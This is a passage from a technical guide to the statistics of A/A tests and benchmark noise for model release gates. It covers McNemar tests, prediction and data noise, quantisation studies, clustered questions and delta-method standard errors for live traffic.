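which has a variance of 2σ². Any two differences share the term e₀, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is 0.5.

Suppose the gate blocks at a one-sided 5% level, so that a rerun fails if it scores more than 1.645 × √2 × σ, or 2.33σ, below the baseline. Each rerun will fail about 20% of the time if the baseline run scored 1.5σ above the model's true average, but less than 0.01% of the time if it scored 1.5σ below. The failure rate is 5% only on average over many baseline runs. If all 20 reruns share one baseline, the gate will pass them all about 66% of the time, compared with 36% for independent comparisons, so 20 passes are much weaker evidence than they seem.

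Kübler and colleagues compared four runs of their unchanged model with one baseline run, and all four scored slightly higher. If the comparisons were independent, all four would favour the rerun only one time in 16. Because they share a baseline, this happens whenever the baseline is the lowest of five equally good runs, which has a one in five chance.

The remedy is to use each run only once. The lab makes 40 runs and compares the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which gives 20 independent comparisons. Choosing the pairs in advance prevents anyone from picking convenient ones. Comparing all 780 possible pairs would estimate the rejection rate somewhat more precisely, but the simple formulas for the number of runs would no longer apply because many of the comparisons share runs.

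A gate that reuses one stored baseline score for every candidate has the same problem in its real decisions. If the score came from a lucky run, the gate will keep falsely rejecting candidates until someone replaces the score. Rerunning the baseline for each candidate, or storing the average of many runs, avoids this.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the gate passes 20 independent A/A runs. If its true rejection rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^20. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

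r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

A gate that completes 20 A/A runs without a rejection could still have a rejection rate of 14%, which could mean 14 false rollbacks in every 100 sound updates. It takes 59 clean runs to show that the rate is below 5%, 149 for below 2%, and 299 for below 1%. Showing a rate below 2% takes 236 runs if there is one rejection and 313 if there are two.

*NormDetect* (2026), which evaluates detectors of machine-written web text, uses the same kind of bound as a pass mark. A detector passes only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of flagging human writers is at most 1%, both overall and in each section of a website, such as news or recipes. A lab could likewise require its gate to meet a limit for each type of release, since a low overall rate of false rejections can hide a high rate for one type.

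A sound gate can easily fail to reach these numbers. A gate with a true rejection rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 runs without a rejection. To have about an 80% chance of showing that this gate's rate is below 2%, the lab needs roughly 1,000 runs, which is easy with logged traffic but usually impractical with live canaries. It makes sense to measure the rate of the live checks with thousands of log splits, and to use a few dozen live runs to look for large faults that a log can't reveal.

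Sometimes the question is whether an observed rate is too high. Suppose a check with a nominal rate of 5% rejects 8 of 100 identical pairs. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of eight or more rejections is

1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k) ≈ 13%,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 7. Eight is therefore unremarkable and within the range of one to nine that O'Reilly considers normal. Ten or more would happen only about 3% of the time and would justify an investigation.

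The eight rejections don't show that the check is sound either, because the 95% confidence interval for its true false-rejection rate runs from 3.5% to 15%. The lab could run 300 more tests and judge them separately from the first 100. If the check also rejected 8% of those, the chance of a result at least that high with a true rate of 5% would be only about 2%. If the 8 rejections in 100 were instead verdicts of a whole gate with a 2% false-rejection budget, the lab would need no further tests, because a gate that met its budget would reject at least that many only about one time in 1,000.

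Estimating the rate precisely takes more tests. *Evaluating Variance Estimates with Relative Efficiency* (Karhadkar, Klys and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and the University of California, Los Angeles, calculates that measuring a nominal 10% rate to within about 1 percentage point at 90% confidence takes about 2,500 A/A tests, with 5,000 separate arms. The standard error of the measured rate over n independent tests is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), which is 0.6 points at n = 2,500, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives the margin. By the same formula, estimating a 2% rate to within half a point takes about 2,100 tests.

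### Checking the p-values instead of counting rejections

Counting only rejections discards information. P-values of 0.06 and 0.9 both count as passes, although a series of values near 0.06 would be suspicious. In sound A/A tests, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A histogram of the p-values shows large departures from a uniform distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Sherman and Singh use, is a more objective check. It finds the largest gap between the share of p-values below each level and the level itself. With 100 p-values, a gap of more than about 0.13 is unusual. Microsoft uses the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Either test will raise false alarms if the lab applies it to hundreds of metrics, so the lab needs to set a strict threshold for the test.

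Another check uses the t-statistic, the measured difference divided by its estimated standard error. For identical models and large samples, t should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of t² should be 1. An average of 1.44 suggests that the true standard error is 1.2 (the square root of 1.44) times the gate's estimate, or that the two arms differ. An average below 1 suggests that the gate's standard error is too large.

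Karhadkar and colleagues compared the average of t² with counting rejections. In each simulated A/A test, they drew 1,000 values for each arm from the same uniform distribution, then multiplied the correct variance by random noise that averaged 1, to imitate a platform that sometimes overestimates the variance and sometimes underestimates it. They varied the amount of noise and the number of tests (100 to 10,000), and repeated each combination 500 times to see how often each statistic detected the fault. Counting rejections needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many tests as the average of t² to reach the same power. Kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, reduced the number of tests needed by a similar amount, but less consistently.

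All of these tests were simulated, with well-behaved data and only one kind of fault. At a moderate noise level, where the estimated variance was typically off by about 20%, every method needed several thousand tests to detect the fault. A fault of that size hardly matters in practice, since it would raise a 10% false-positive rate only to about 10.6%.

A standard error that is always too small is a more serious fault for a release gate, and the average of t² also helps detect it. Suppose the true standard error is 20% larger than the gate assumes. A two-sided test at the 5% level then rejects identical models about 10% of the time. With 100 A/A tests, raising an alarm at nine or more rejections would detect the fault about 70% of the time. Raising an alarm when the average of t² exceeds 1.24 would detect it about 83% of the time, with slightly fewer false alarms.

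Averaging t² has a much greater advantage over counting rejections when the threshold is strict. To show by counting that a check rejects less than 0.1% of the time, the lab needs 2,995 runs without a rejection. To detect a small, constant error in the standard error, averaging t² takes about one-eighteenth as many tests as counting rejections at that level. But this assumes that t follows the normal curve far into its tails, which is often false for skewed metrics. For live checks, the lab can test the assumption by splitting a log 100,000 times and counting the p-values below 0.001, of which there should be about 100.

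The average of t² can also look perfect when a metric is useless. Microsoft found a metric for which all 200 simulated A/A tests gave a p-value of about 0.32. A logging error had given one user more than a million clicks, while most users had between one and ten. Whichever arm received that user, the difference between the arms was about as large as its own standard error, so t was always close to 1 or −1. The average of t² was therefore about 1, and no test was significant at the 5% level. A gate with this check would never reject an identical model, but it would also miss almost any real regression. (In a one-sided test, the p-values would cluster near 0.16 and 0.84.)

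### Finding the cause from the pattern

The recorded p-values and verdicts usually narrow down the cause of a failed A/A test.

| Pattern in the A/A results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too many small p-values on most checks | The standard errors are too small, often because the gate treats related observations, such as one user's messages, as independent |
| Too few small p-values | The standard errors are too large, often because the gate ignores that both arms answered the same questions, or there are too few events for the test to reject |
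| A problem with one metric only | That metric has extreme values, counts a rare event or has a logging fault |
| A problem at one traffic split only | The metric is skewed and the smaller arm has too few users, or the system assigns users wrongly at that split |
| The same arm loses almost every time | The system does not treat the two arms alike |
| Uniform p-values but too many rejected runs | The gate lacks a correction for multiple checks, or it has a blocking rule without a significance test |

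Too few small p-values usually mean that the gate is missing regressions it could have caught. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the shared questions can make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. A test with a nominal 5% threshold would then reject identical models only about 0.01% of the time, and would need a much larger drop to block a bad one.

Some tests are designed to reject identical models less often than their threshold allows. *AgentProv* (2026) presents a test of whether an online provider is serving the model it claims to. It compared two halves of the same model's answers, for 36 models and 24 combinations of sample sizes, and the test rejected once in 864 comparisons. A test that rejected exactly 5% of the time would have done so about 43 times. Small counts can also lower the rejection rate. If only six questions flip between two runs of identical models,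 the chance that all six go against the candidate is 1.6%, and the chance that at least five do is 11%. An exact test with a 5% threshold can therefore reject only when all six do, so its false-rejection rate is 1.6%. The p-values of such a test can't be uniform even when nothing is wrong, so the lab should compare them with the few values that are possible.

The standard remedy for extreme values is to cap them. Microsoft suggests, for example, treating every user with more than 50 clicks as having 50. In Sherman and Singh's example, capping the skewed metric at its 99th percentile made the p-values uniform again, even with the 95/5 split. Capping is riskier in a release gate, because the extreme values may be the harm the gate is meant to detect. If the lab caps response times at 60 seconds, a candidate that sometimes hangs for ten minutes will look only slightly slow. To catch this, the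 gate can also count the requests that reach the cap.

Rare events are harder to deal with. One of Microsoft's metrics counted an action that only 15 users had taken, and 200 simulated tests produced just eight different p-values. Microsoft advises dropping such a metric, or at least not relying on it. A lab still has to check for leaks of personal data even if they are rare, but it can test both models on prompts designed to provoke them, which should produce enough leaks to compare.

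## Estimating noise in benchmark comparisons

Two runs of one model can get different benchmark scores because of the model, the hardware, the grader or the software around an agent. A lab has to know how large these differences usually are before it can tell whether a candidate's lower score reflects a real decline. A/A tests, which rerun the baseline, measure some of this noise, but not the noise that retraining adds to a candidate's score.

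### Why one model scores differently on two runs

Sampling is the most obvious cause of noise. Above temperature 0, a model picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, at a temperature of 0.3. They chose this temperature so that about 20% of the questions would flip between correct and incorrect each time. The result never changed on 5,604 questions, so all the noise came from the others.

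Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness but not the rounding differences that come from adding numbers in a different order. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor repeats the same matrix multiplication exactly, so the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. An A/A test may therefore show fewer flips on a quiet test server than on a busy one.

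Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding differences change benchmark scores at temperature 0. They ran four small models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. The AIME'24 figure is about what you would get if a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct (9.1 points). Reasoning models write long solutions, and their two most probable next words often have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding difference has many chances to change the answer. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. A gate could run its benchmarks in 32-bit arithmetic,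 but it would no longer be testing the model as users receive it.

Many benchmarks use a second language model to grade the answers, and this judge adds noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade the same answers ten times at temperature 0. On one benchmark of paired answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%, so a lab has to measure the noise of the judge it uses. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the changes mostly cancelled out over a benchmark, and no model's overall win or loss against the reference model reversed.

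Judges' verdicts are least stable when the two answers are similarly good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI judges compare 29 such pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. The study ran the judges at temperature 1 and randomized the order of the answers, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

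Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that a judge's scores at Airbnb shifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real improvements were only 1–3%. The team now stores every grade and reuses it whenever a model gives the same answer again. This is fair to an identical candidate because the same answer always gets the same grade. But a retrained candidate will word more of its answers differently, and each new wording gets a new, noisy grade. A lab has to stop reusing grades to measure how noisy its judge is.

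Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, vary even more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, with ten runs each on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably lower the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 points, so a gate that blocks any drop of more than one point would reject an identical agent about 32% of the time.

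The initial difference between runs can be as small as one word. In two runs of one task at temperature 0, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put the fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

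Other agent benchmarks show similar instability. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) flipped between two runs of one model at temperature 0. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent's quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs, yet 16 of the 32 test cases gave mixed results. Most of that variation came from whether the agent finished the task, not from the judge's scores.

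The agent's computing environment also affects scores, since a slow machine can push an agent past a time limit. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory and now allows eight hours for every task, which reduced timeouts. The first digit of the version number goes up whenever a change of this kind makes old scores unusable, and a gate should then rerun its baseline.

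### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits all this variation into prediction noise and data noise. Let A(x, ε) be a model's score on question x, where ε stands for everything random about the run. Then

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The first term is the data variance, which measures how much the model's expected score varies from question to question. The second is the prediction variance, which measures how much the score varies on a single question, averaged over all questions. Dividing the total by the number of questions N and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average score.

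A lab can reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers to each question. Averaging does not reduce data noise, but giving both models the same questions does, because a hard question then lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Wang illustrates the gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using typical pairs of models that solve about half of them.

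| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed at the two-sided 5% level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The first row follows from the usual formula. Each model's score has a standard error of √(0.25 / 164), or about 4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large. Pairing and averaging each help about equally when used alone, because each removes most of one kind of noise and leaves the other.

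Now let both arms be the same model, with separate runs ε₁ and ε₂. On every question, the model has the same expected score in both arms, so the expected difference is zero and the data variance disappears:

Var(A₁ − A₂) = 0 + E_x(Var[A₁] + Var[A₂]) = 2 × E_x(Var_ε[A]).

An A/A test on shared questions contains only prediction noise. If the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, it will be right in one arm and wrong in the other with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this probability over all questions is the flip rate, which is also the per-question variance of the difference between the arms' scores.

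Labs often estimate prediction noise from the standard deviation of a few total scores, which is wasteful. In Wang's example, a model answers 100 questions five times each, with a 50% chance of being right each time. A variance estimated from the five totals is typically off by about 70%. Calculating the variance for each question and then averaging reduces the typical error to about 3%. This requires no extra runs, but the gate has to store the results for each question.

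### Counting flips with McNemar's test

Question-level results also lead to a simple test of whether a candidate is worse. Each question falls into one of four cells.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | d | b |
| **Baseline wrong** | c | a |

The baseline scores (b + d)/N and the candidate scores (c + d)/N, so the candidate's drop is (b − c)/N. Questions on which the two models agree cancel out, leaving b losses and c gains.

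If the models are identical, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. For a question with success probability p, the chance of right then wrong is p(1 − p), and the chance of wrong then right is (1 − p)p. The number of losses among b + c flips therefore behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of at least b heads:

p-value = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c.

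This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar published an approximate two-sided version. The exact test also works for different models of equal quality if the questions are drawn independently from the population the lab cares about, because losses and gains are then equally likely across that population.

In the earlier example, two models differ on 40 of 400 questions. With 25 losses and 15 gains, the candidate scores 2.5 points lower and the p-value is 7.7%. With 26 losses and 14 gains, it scores 3 points lower and the p-value is 4.0%. At a 5% threshold, the gate passes the first candidate and blocks the second.

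The same counts give the standard error. Score each question −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. If P_b and P_c are the probabilities of a loss and a gain, the variance of this score is

P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)².

Under the null hypothesis, P_b equals P_c, so the second part is zero and the variance is the flip rate f. The standard error of the difference is √(f/N), which in the example is √(0.1 / 400), or 1.6 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 3.2 points for models with 70% accuracy, and the gate could block only if the drop were about twice as large.

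### The Amazon study

Kübler and colleagues, at Amazon, applied this test to models modified to make them cheaper to run. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. The baseline was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight H100 processors. The four reruns mentioned earlier should have lost no accuracy: they repeated the same command, switched to a different inference engine, used one processor instead of eight, and used older A100 processors. Six other versions were quantised, meaning they stored some of their numbers with fewer bits.

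The study combines the benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up all losses and all gains and applies the McNemar test once.
- The max-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses with the same numbers of flips to see how often chance alone produces a value that large.
- Fisher's method computes a p-value for each of the T benchmarks and adds up −2 ln(p). If nothing is wrong, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

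The pooled test suits broad faults, the max-drop test suits narrow ones, and Fisher's method lies in between. The study flags a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Change in score (points) | Flip rate | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | +0.02 | 1.31% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Different engine | +0.08 | 2.76% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
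| One processor | +0.01 | 2.40% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| A100 processors | +0.14 | 2.73% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4-bit weights (w4a16) | −1.73 | 12.63% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.71% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8-bit weights (w8a16) | −0.11 | 4.45% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| FP8, scaled while running (FP8-dynamic) | −0.05 | 7.58% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (w8a8) | −0.02 | 7.46% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
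| 8-bit attention and its cache (KV-FP8) | −0.79 | 9.03% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

None of the four reruns came close to being flagged. The formula also reproduces the published standard error in the first row, where a flip rate of 1.31% gives √(0.0131 / 25,282), or 0.07 points. Ignoring the pairing would give √(2 × 0.424 × 0.576 / 25,282), or 0.44 points, about six times too large. Of the 331 flips in that rerun, 328 were in the MATH benchmark, so prediction noise can be concentrated in one benchmark and almost absent from the rest of the suite.

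The direction of the flips matters more than their number, as FP8 and KV-FP8 show. Both versions changed the result on about 9% of questions, but FP8 had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, while KV-FP8 had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. A rule that blocks any model with more than 5% flips would reject both, though only KV-FP8 shows evidence of harm. Its drop of 0.79 points is more than four standard errors in a paired test but only 1.8 in an unpaired one, so an unpaired test with a 2% false-rejection rate would have passed it.

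The tests also flagged three of four quantised versions of the larger Llama 3.3 70B, one of two versions of Mistral Small, and a version of the 8B base model from which the developers had removed half the weights. The worst result, a 39-point drop in the 70B model with 4-bit weights, seems to come from a bug in the inference engine, because a spot check with another engine showed a much smaller loss.

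The 8B model with 8-bit weights (w8a16) also crosses the study's 5% threshold on two of the three tests, though the text does not discuss this. The result comes mainly from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, where 17 of 21 flips were losses. It may reflect a real weakness or chance. If quantisation had harmed none of the six 8B versions, at least one would still do this badly on the max-drop test about 8% of the time.

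Flagging a model when it fails any of three tests can raise the false-rejection rate to as much as 15%. A lab that wants an overall rate of 5% can use a threshold of 1.67% for each test, which is the Bonferroni correction described earlier. The 8-bit-weight model would still fail, but the 70B model with KV-FP8 would pass because its lowest p-value is 2.5%. Kübler and colleagues use that model's 0.3-point drop to show how small a loss their method can detect, but the method detects it only without the correction.

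Four reruns without a false rejection are weak evidence that the false-rejection rate is right. Simulations with 1 to 20 benchmarks and 1,000 trials per setting provide stronger evidence, because each test rejected equal models at most about 5% of the time.

### Why thresholds from reruns are too tight for real updates

It is tempting to rerun the baseline a few times, measure the spread, and block any candidate that falls outside it. The Amazon figures show what would happen. The exact rerun had a standard error of 0.072 points, so a one-sided 5% threshold would be 1.645 × 0.072, or 0.12 points. Now suppose a candidate is just as good as the baseline but flips on 8.7% of questions, as FP8 did. Its standard error is √(0.087 / 25,282), or 0.186 points, and it fails with probability

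Φ(−0.118 / 0.186) ≈ 26%.

The gate would reject identical models 5% of the time, as intended, and equally good but different models five times as often.

A retrained model's answers may well flip more often than a quantised copy's. Across many model pairs, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. For two models near 42%, that implies a flip rate of about 24%, and the 0.12-point threshold would reject an equally accurate candidate about 35% of the time. Most routine updates probably have a flip rate between those of a quantised copy and an unrelated model.

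The gate has to estimate the variance separately for each candidate, using the questions that only one of the candidate and the baseline answers correctly. The exact McNemar test does this automatically. An A/A test can still show whether the p-values are correct when the models are identical, but the gate should not use the spread of its score differences as the rejection threshold.

When a gate's threshold is based on reruns of the same model, averaging over many runs makes the gate reject equally good models more often. Suppose a single comparison has 4 points of prediction noise, and a different model of equal quality adds 1.5 points of data noise. These figures are close to Wang's for HumanEval. With one run per arm, a 5% threshold set from reruns rejects the equal model about 6% of the time. If the lab averages 100 runs per arm, the prediction noise falls to 0.4 points and the threshold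 shrinks with it, but the data noise stays at 1.5, so the gate rejects the equal model about 34% of the time.

Data noise can be irrelevant when the lab cares about the particular questions in a benchmark and not about a wider population of questions. This may be true of a fixed list of dangerous requests that the model must refuse. A candidate that reliably fails more of them than the baseline is worse for the lab's purpose, so a lower score is excusable only if prediction noise could explain it. The lab still has to measure the candidate's own prediction noise, which may be larger than the baseline's.

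A lab might instead calibrate its gate on pairs of models trained from the same recipe with different random seeds. These pairs do include data noise, but the two models in a pair may not be equally good. When Wang compared such pairs, one benchmark produced more significant differences than chance would explain and another produced fewer. The pairs are useful for estimating a realistic flip rate, but if the gate rejects one of the models, the rejection isn't necessarily false.

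### Repeated answers

If the lab collects K answers per question from each model, the variance of the paired difference in average scores is

(data variance of the difference)/N + (prediction variance of the difference)/(NK).

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training), the data noise on SWE-bench Verified was about one-sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would make the two equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size. Beyond that point, data noise is the larger of the two, so adding questions helps more than adding answers. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These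 estimates include only prediction noise, so they may be too low for agents built on different models.

The gate must not count repeated answers as extra questions. The earlier candidate had 25 losses and 15 gains. If each model repeated its own answers exactly on three more runs, counting every run would give 100 losses and 60 gains. The McNemar p-value would fall from 7.7% to about 0.1%, although the reruns added no information.

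Kübler and colleagues avoid this with a permutation test. The gate averages each model's scores on each question and subtracts one average from the other. It then reverses the sign of each difference at random, as if the two models had swapped places on that question, and recalculates the overall drop. If s of m such shuffles give a drop at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (s + 1)/(m + 1).

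This test was applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, with 24 answers to every question on two benchmarks. A rerun scored 0.47 points higher, and the test did not detect a difference (p = 0.76). Limiting the model's context to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000 lowered the score by 7 points, which the test clearly detected.

The permutation test also handles partial credit. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark with continuous scores, it gave a p-value of 0.0014 for a model with 8-bit weights. Converting the scores to right or wrong before the test raised the p-value to 0.047.

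Since only flips carry information about a difference, a lab can also save money by dropping questions that never flip. Kübler and colleagues removed the MMLU-Pro questions whose result stayed the same in all ten runs, which nearly halved the test and kept 86–89% of the flips in two quantised models. This is riskier for retrained candidates, because training can damage a skill that the baseline always had, and the damage would appear on exactly the questions the lab removed. A safer compromise is to keep a random sample of the stable questions.

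### Clustered questions

Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. Misinterpreting the passage may cause a candidate to fail the whole group, so its losses are not independent. If each group has m questions and the differences within it have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is about 1.5 times the formula's value, and a nominal 5% test rejects equal models about 13% of the time. Wang omits this correction but notes that it could matter a great deal.

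To correct for clusters, the gate can add up the losses minus the gains within each group g to get a total S_g, and use

standard error = √(Σ S_g²) / N.

If every group contains one question, this reduces to the earlier formula. A permutation test must also account for the groups, by reversing all the signs in a group together. Both methods need a reasonable number of groups, because ten passages give only ten independent observations, however many questions they have.

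An ordinary A/A test usually misses this problem. When a model answers questions about the same passage separately, its random errors on them are independent, even if the passage is hard. The correlation appears only when the two models have different weights and one is better at answering questions about that passage.

In *WatchPoint*, the share of agent tasks passed fell from 30% to zero in one project and from 25% to zero in two others between runs of the same model. Tasks within a project seem to succeed or fail together, so a gate should treat each project as a cluster even when it compares identical agents.

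### Small test sets

The normal approximation is accurate only when a fair number of questions flip. Suppose only three questions flip on a 30-question test, and all three are losses. Dividing the drop by its standard error gives 3/√3 = 1.73 and an approximate p-value of 4.2%, so a gate with a 5% threshold blocks the candidate. But the exact p-value is 12.5%, the chance that three fair coin tosses all come up heads.

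Unpaired formulas can fail more badly. If a model gets all 30 questions right, √(p(1 − p)/N) gives a standard error of zero, as if the test measured the model's ability perfectly. Ayyagari cites Bowyer and colleagues, who found that confidence intervals based on the normal approximation greatly understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks.

The exact McNemar test and the permutation test control false rejections at any sample size, provided the questions or clusters are independent. With few questions, though, they can miss large drops in performance. A check with a 0.1% threshold, as in the earlier budget for 20 checks, can't block a candidate until at least ten questions have flipped, and if exactly ten flip, all of them must be losses. On a 30-question test, ten losses are a drop of 33 percentage points.

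## Estimating noise in live traffic

Live gates usually assign whole users to an arm but measure something smaller, such as conversations, clicks or requests. If a gate treats these as independent observations, as the first version of Ren and Ahn's gate did with turns, it underestimates the noise. This mistake is the most common statistical reason A/A tests fail.

The unit of assignment is whatever the system sends to one arm or the other, and the unit of analysis is whatever the metric averages over. If both are the user, as with conversations per user, the ordinary standard error is correct. If users are assigned but the metric is failures per conversation, the ordinary standard error is usually too small. *Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) gives the example of click-through rate, which is clicks divided by page views. Page views are not independent, because a person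 who clicked on the last page is more likely than average to click on the next. Counting by session or by day doesn't solve the problem, because one person's sessions and days are correlated too.

### 6,000 splits of one experiment

Kohavi and Longbotham describe a case from Microsoft in *Unexpected Results in Online Controlled Experiments* (2010). They randomly split the data from a real experiment 6,000 times. One set of metrics was significant in 5% of the splits, as expected, but another was significant in 30% because its standard errors were too small.

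The size of the error follows from the rejection rate. Let the gate's estimated standard error be a fraction r of the true one. A two-sided 5% test rejects when the measured difference is more than 1.96 estimated standard errors from zero, which is only 1.96r true standard errors. For identical models, this happens with probability

2(1 − Φ(1.96r)).

The rate is 5% at r = 1. A rate of 30% requires 1.96r = 1.04, so r is about 0.53, and the standard errors were roughly half as large as they should have been. The paper's figure of "two-thirds" doesn't match this. Standard errors at two-thirds of their true size would give a rate of 19%, and standard errors that were too small by two-thirds would give 51%. Chance can't explain the gap with 6,000 splits. But the set contained several metrics, and a single ratio may not describe them all.

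### A chatbot with ten conversations per user

Suppose a gate compares the share of failed conversations in two arms. Each user has m = 10 conversations, and the correlation between two conversations of the same user is ρ = 0.2. The formula for clustered benchmark questions applies here too, with users in place of passages. The true variance is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

times what the gate calculates. The estimated standard error is therefore 1/√2.8, or 0.60, of the true one, and a nominal 5% test rejects identical models about 24% of the time. In A/A tests, the average of t² that Karhadkar and colleagues recommend would be close to 2.8 instead of 1, so it estimates the inflation directly.

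Strict thresholds make the problem worse. The gate in the earlier example had 20 checks and a 2% budget, so each check was allowed a one-sided false-rejection rate of 0.1%. With this standard error, each check would instead reject an identical model 3.2% of the time, and the gate would block it 48% of the time if the checks were independent.

Real users are also not equally active. If half of them have 2 conversations and half have 18, the average is still 10, but 90% of conversations come from the more active half. In the formula, m, the number of conversations per user, then has to be averaged over conversations instead of users, so a user with 18 conversations counts 18 times. Here that gives (2² + 18²)/(2 + 18) = 16.4, which raises the false-rejection rate from 24% to 33%.

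Errors of this size also occur in simulations. Deng, Lu and Litz (2017), in *Trustworthy Analysis of Online A/B Tests*, simulated A/A tests with 10,000 users who viewed about 16 pages each. When they assigned users to arms but treated page views as independent, a nominal 5% test rejected 53% of the time for a continuous metric and 26% for a yes-or-no metric. The formula above gives almost the same rates.

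### Repairing the standard error

**Averaging per user** is the simplest repair. The gate calculates each user's failure rate, treats it as one observation, and compares the two arms with an ordinary test. This takes almost no compute, but it changes what the gate measures, because a user with one conversation counts as much as a user with a hundred. Suppose 5% of users account for half of all conversations, and the candidate raises their failure rate from 10% to 14%. The failure rate per conversation rises by 2 points, but the average per user rises by only 0.2 points, so the gate could easily miss a fault that mainly affects heavy users.

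**The delta method** keeps the rate per conversation and corrects only its standard error. It treats the rate as a ratio of two user-level averages, failures per user and conversations per user, and approximates the ratio by a straight line near its true value. For each arm, the gate does the following:

1. Count each user's conversations Nᵢ and failures Sᵢ.
2. Calculate the overall rate R = ΣSᵢ / ΣNᵢ.
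3. Calculate each user's excess failures, Wᵢ = Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ. At an overall rate of 10%, a user with 3 failures in 10 conversations has an excess of 2.
4. Calculate the standard error of the rate, √(ΣWᵢ²) / ΣNᵢ.

The standard error of the difference between arms is the square root of the sum of the two arms' squared standard errors. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) tested the delta method on 1,000 simulated users with very different levels of activity. The true standard error was 0.00895. The delta method's average estimate was 0.00908, while the formula for independent observations gave 0.00522, which would make a 5% test falsely reject about 25% of the time. The delta method takes little computation even on very large logs, but the logs must record which user each conversation belongs to, and each kind of metric needs its own derivation.

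**The bootstrap over users** avoids the derivation. The gate draws a random sample of users from each arm, with replacement, keeps all their conversations, and recalculates the difference between the arms. After several hundred repetitions, the standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error. The gate has to resample users because resampling conversations would again treat conversations from the same user as independent.

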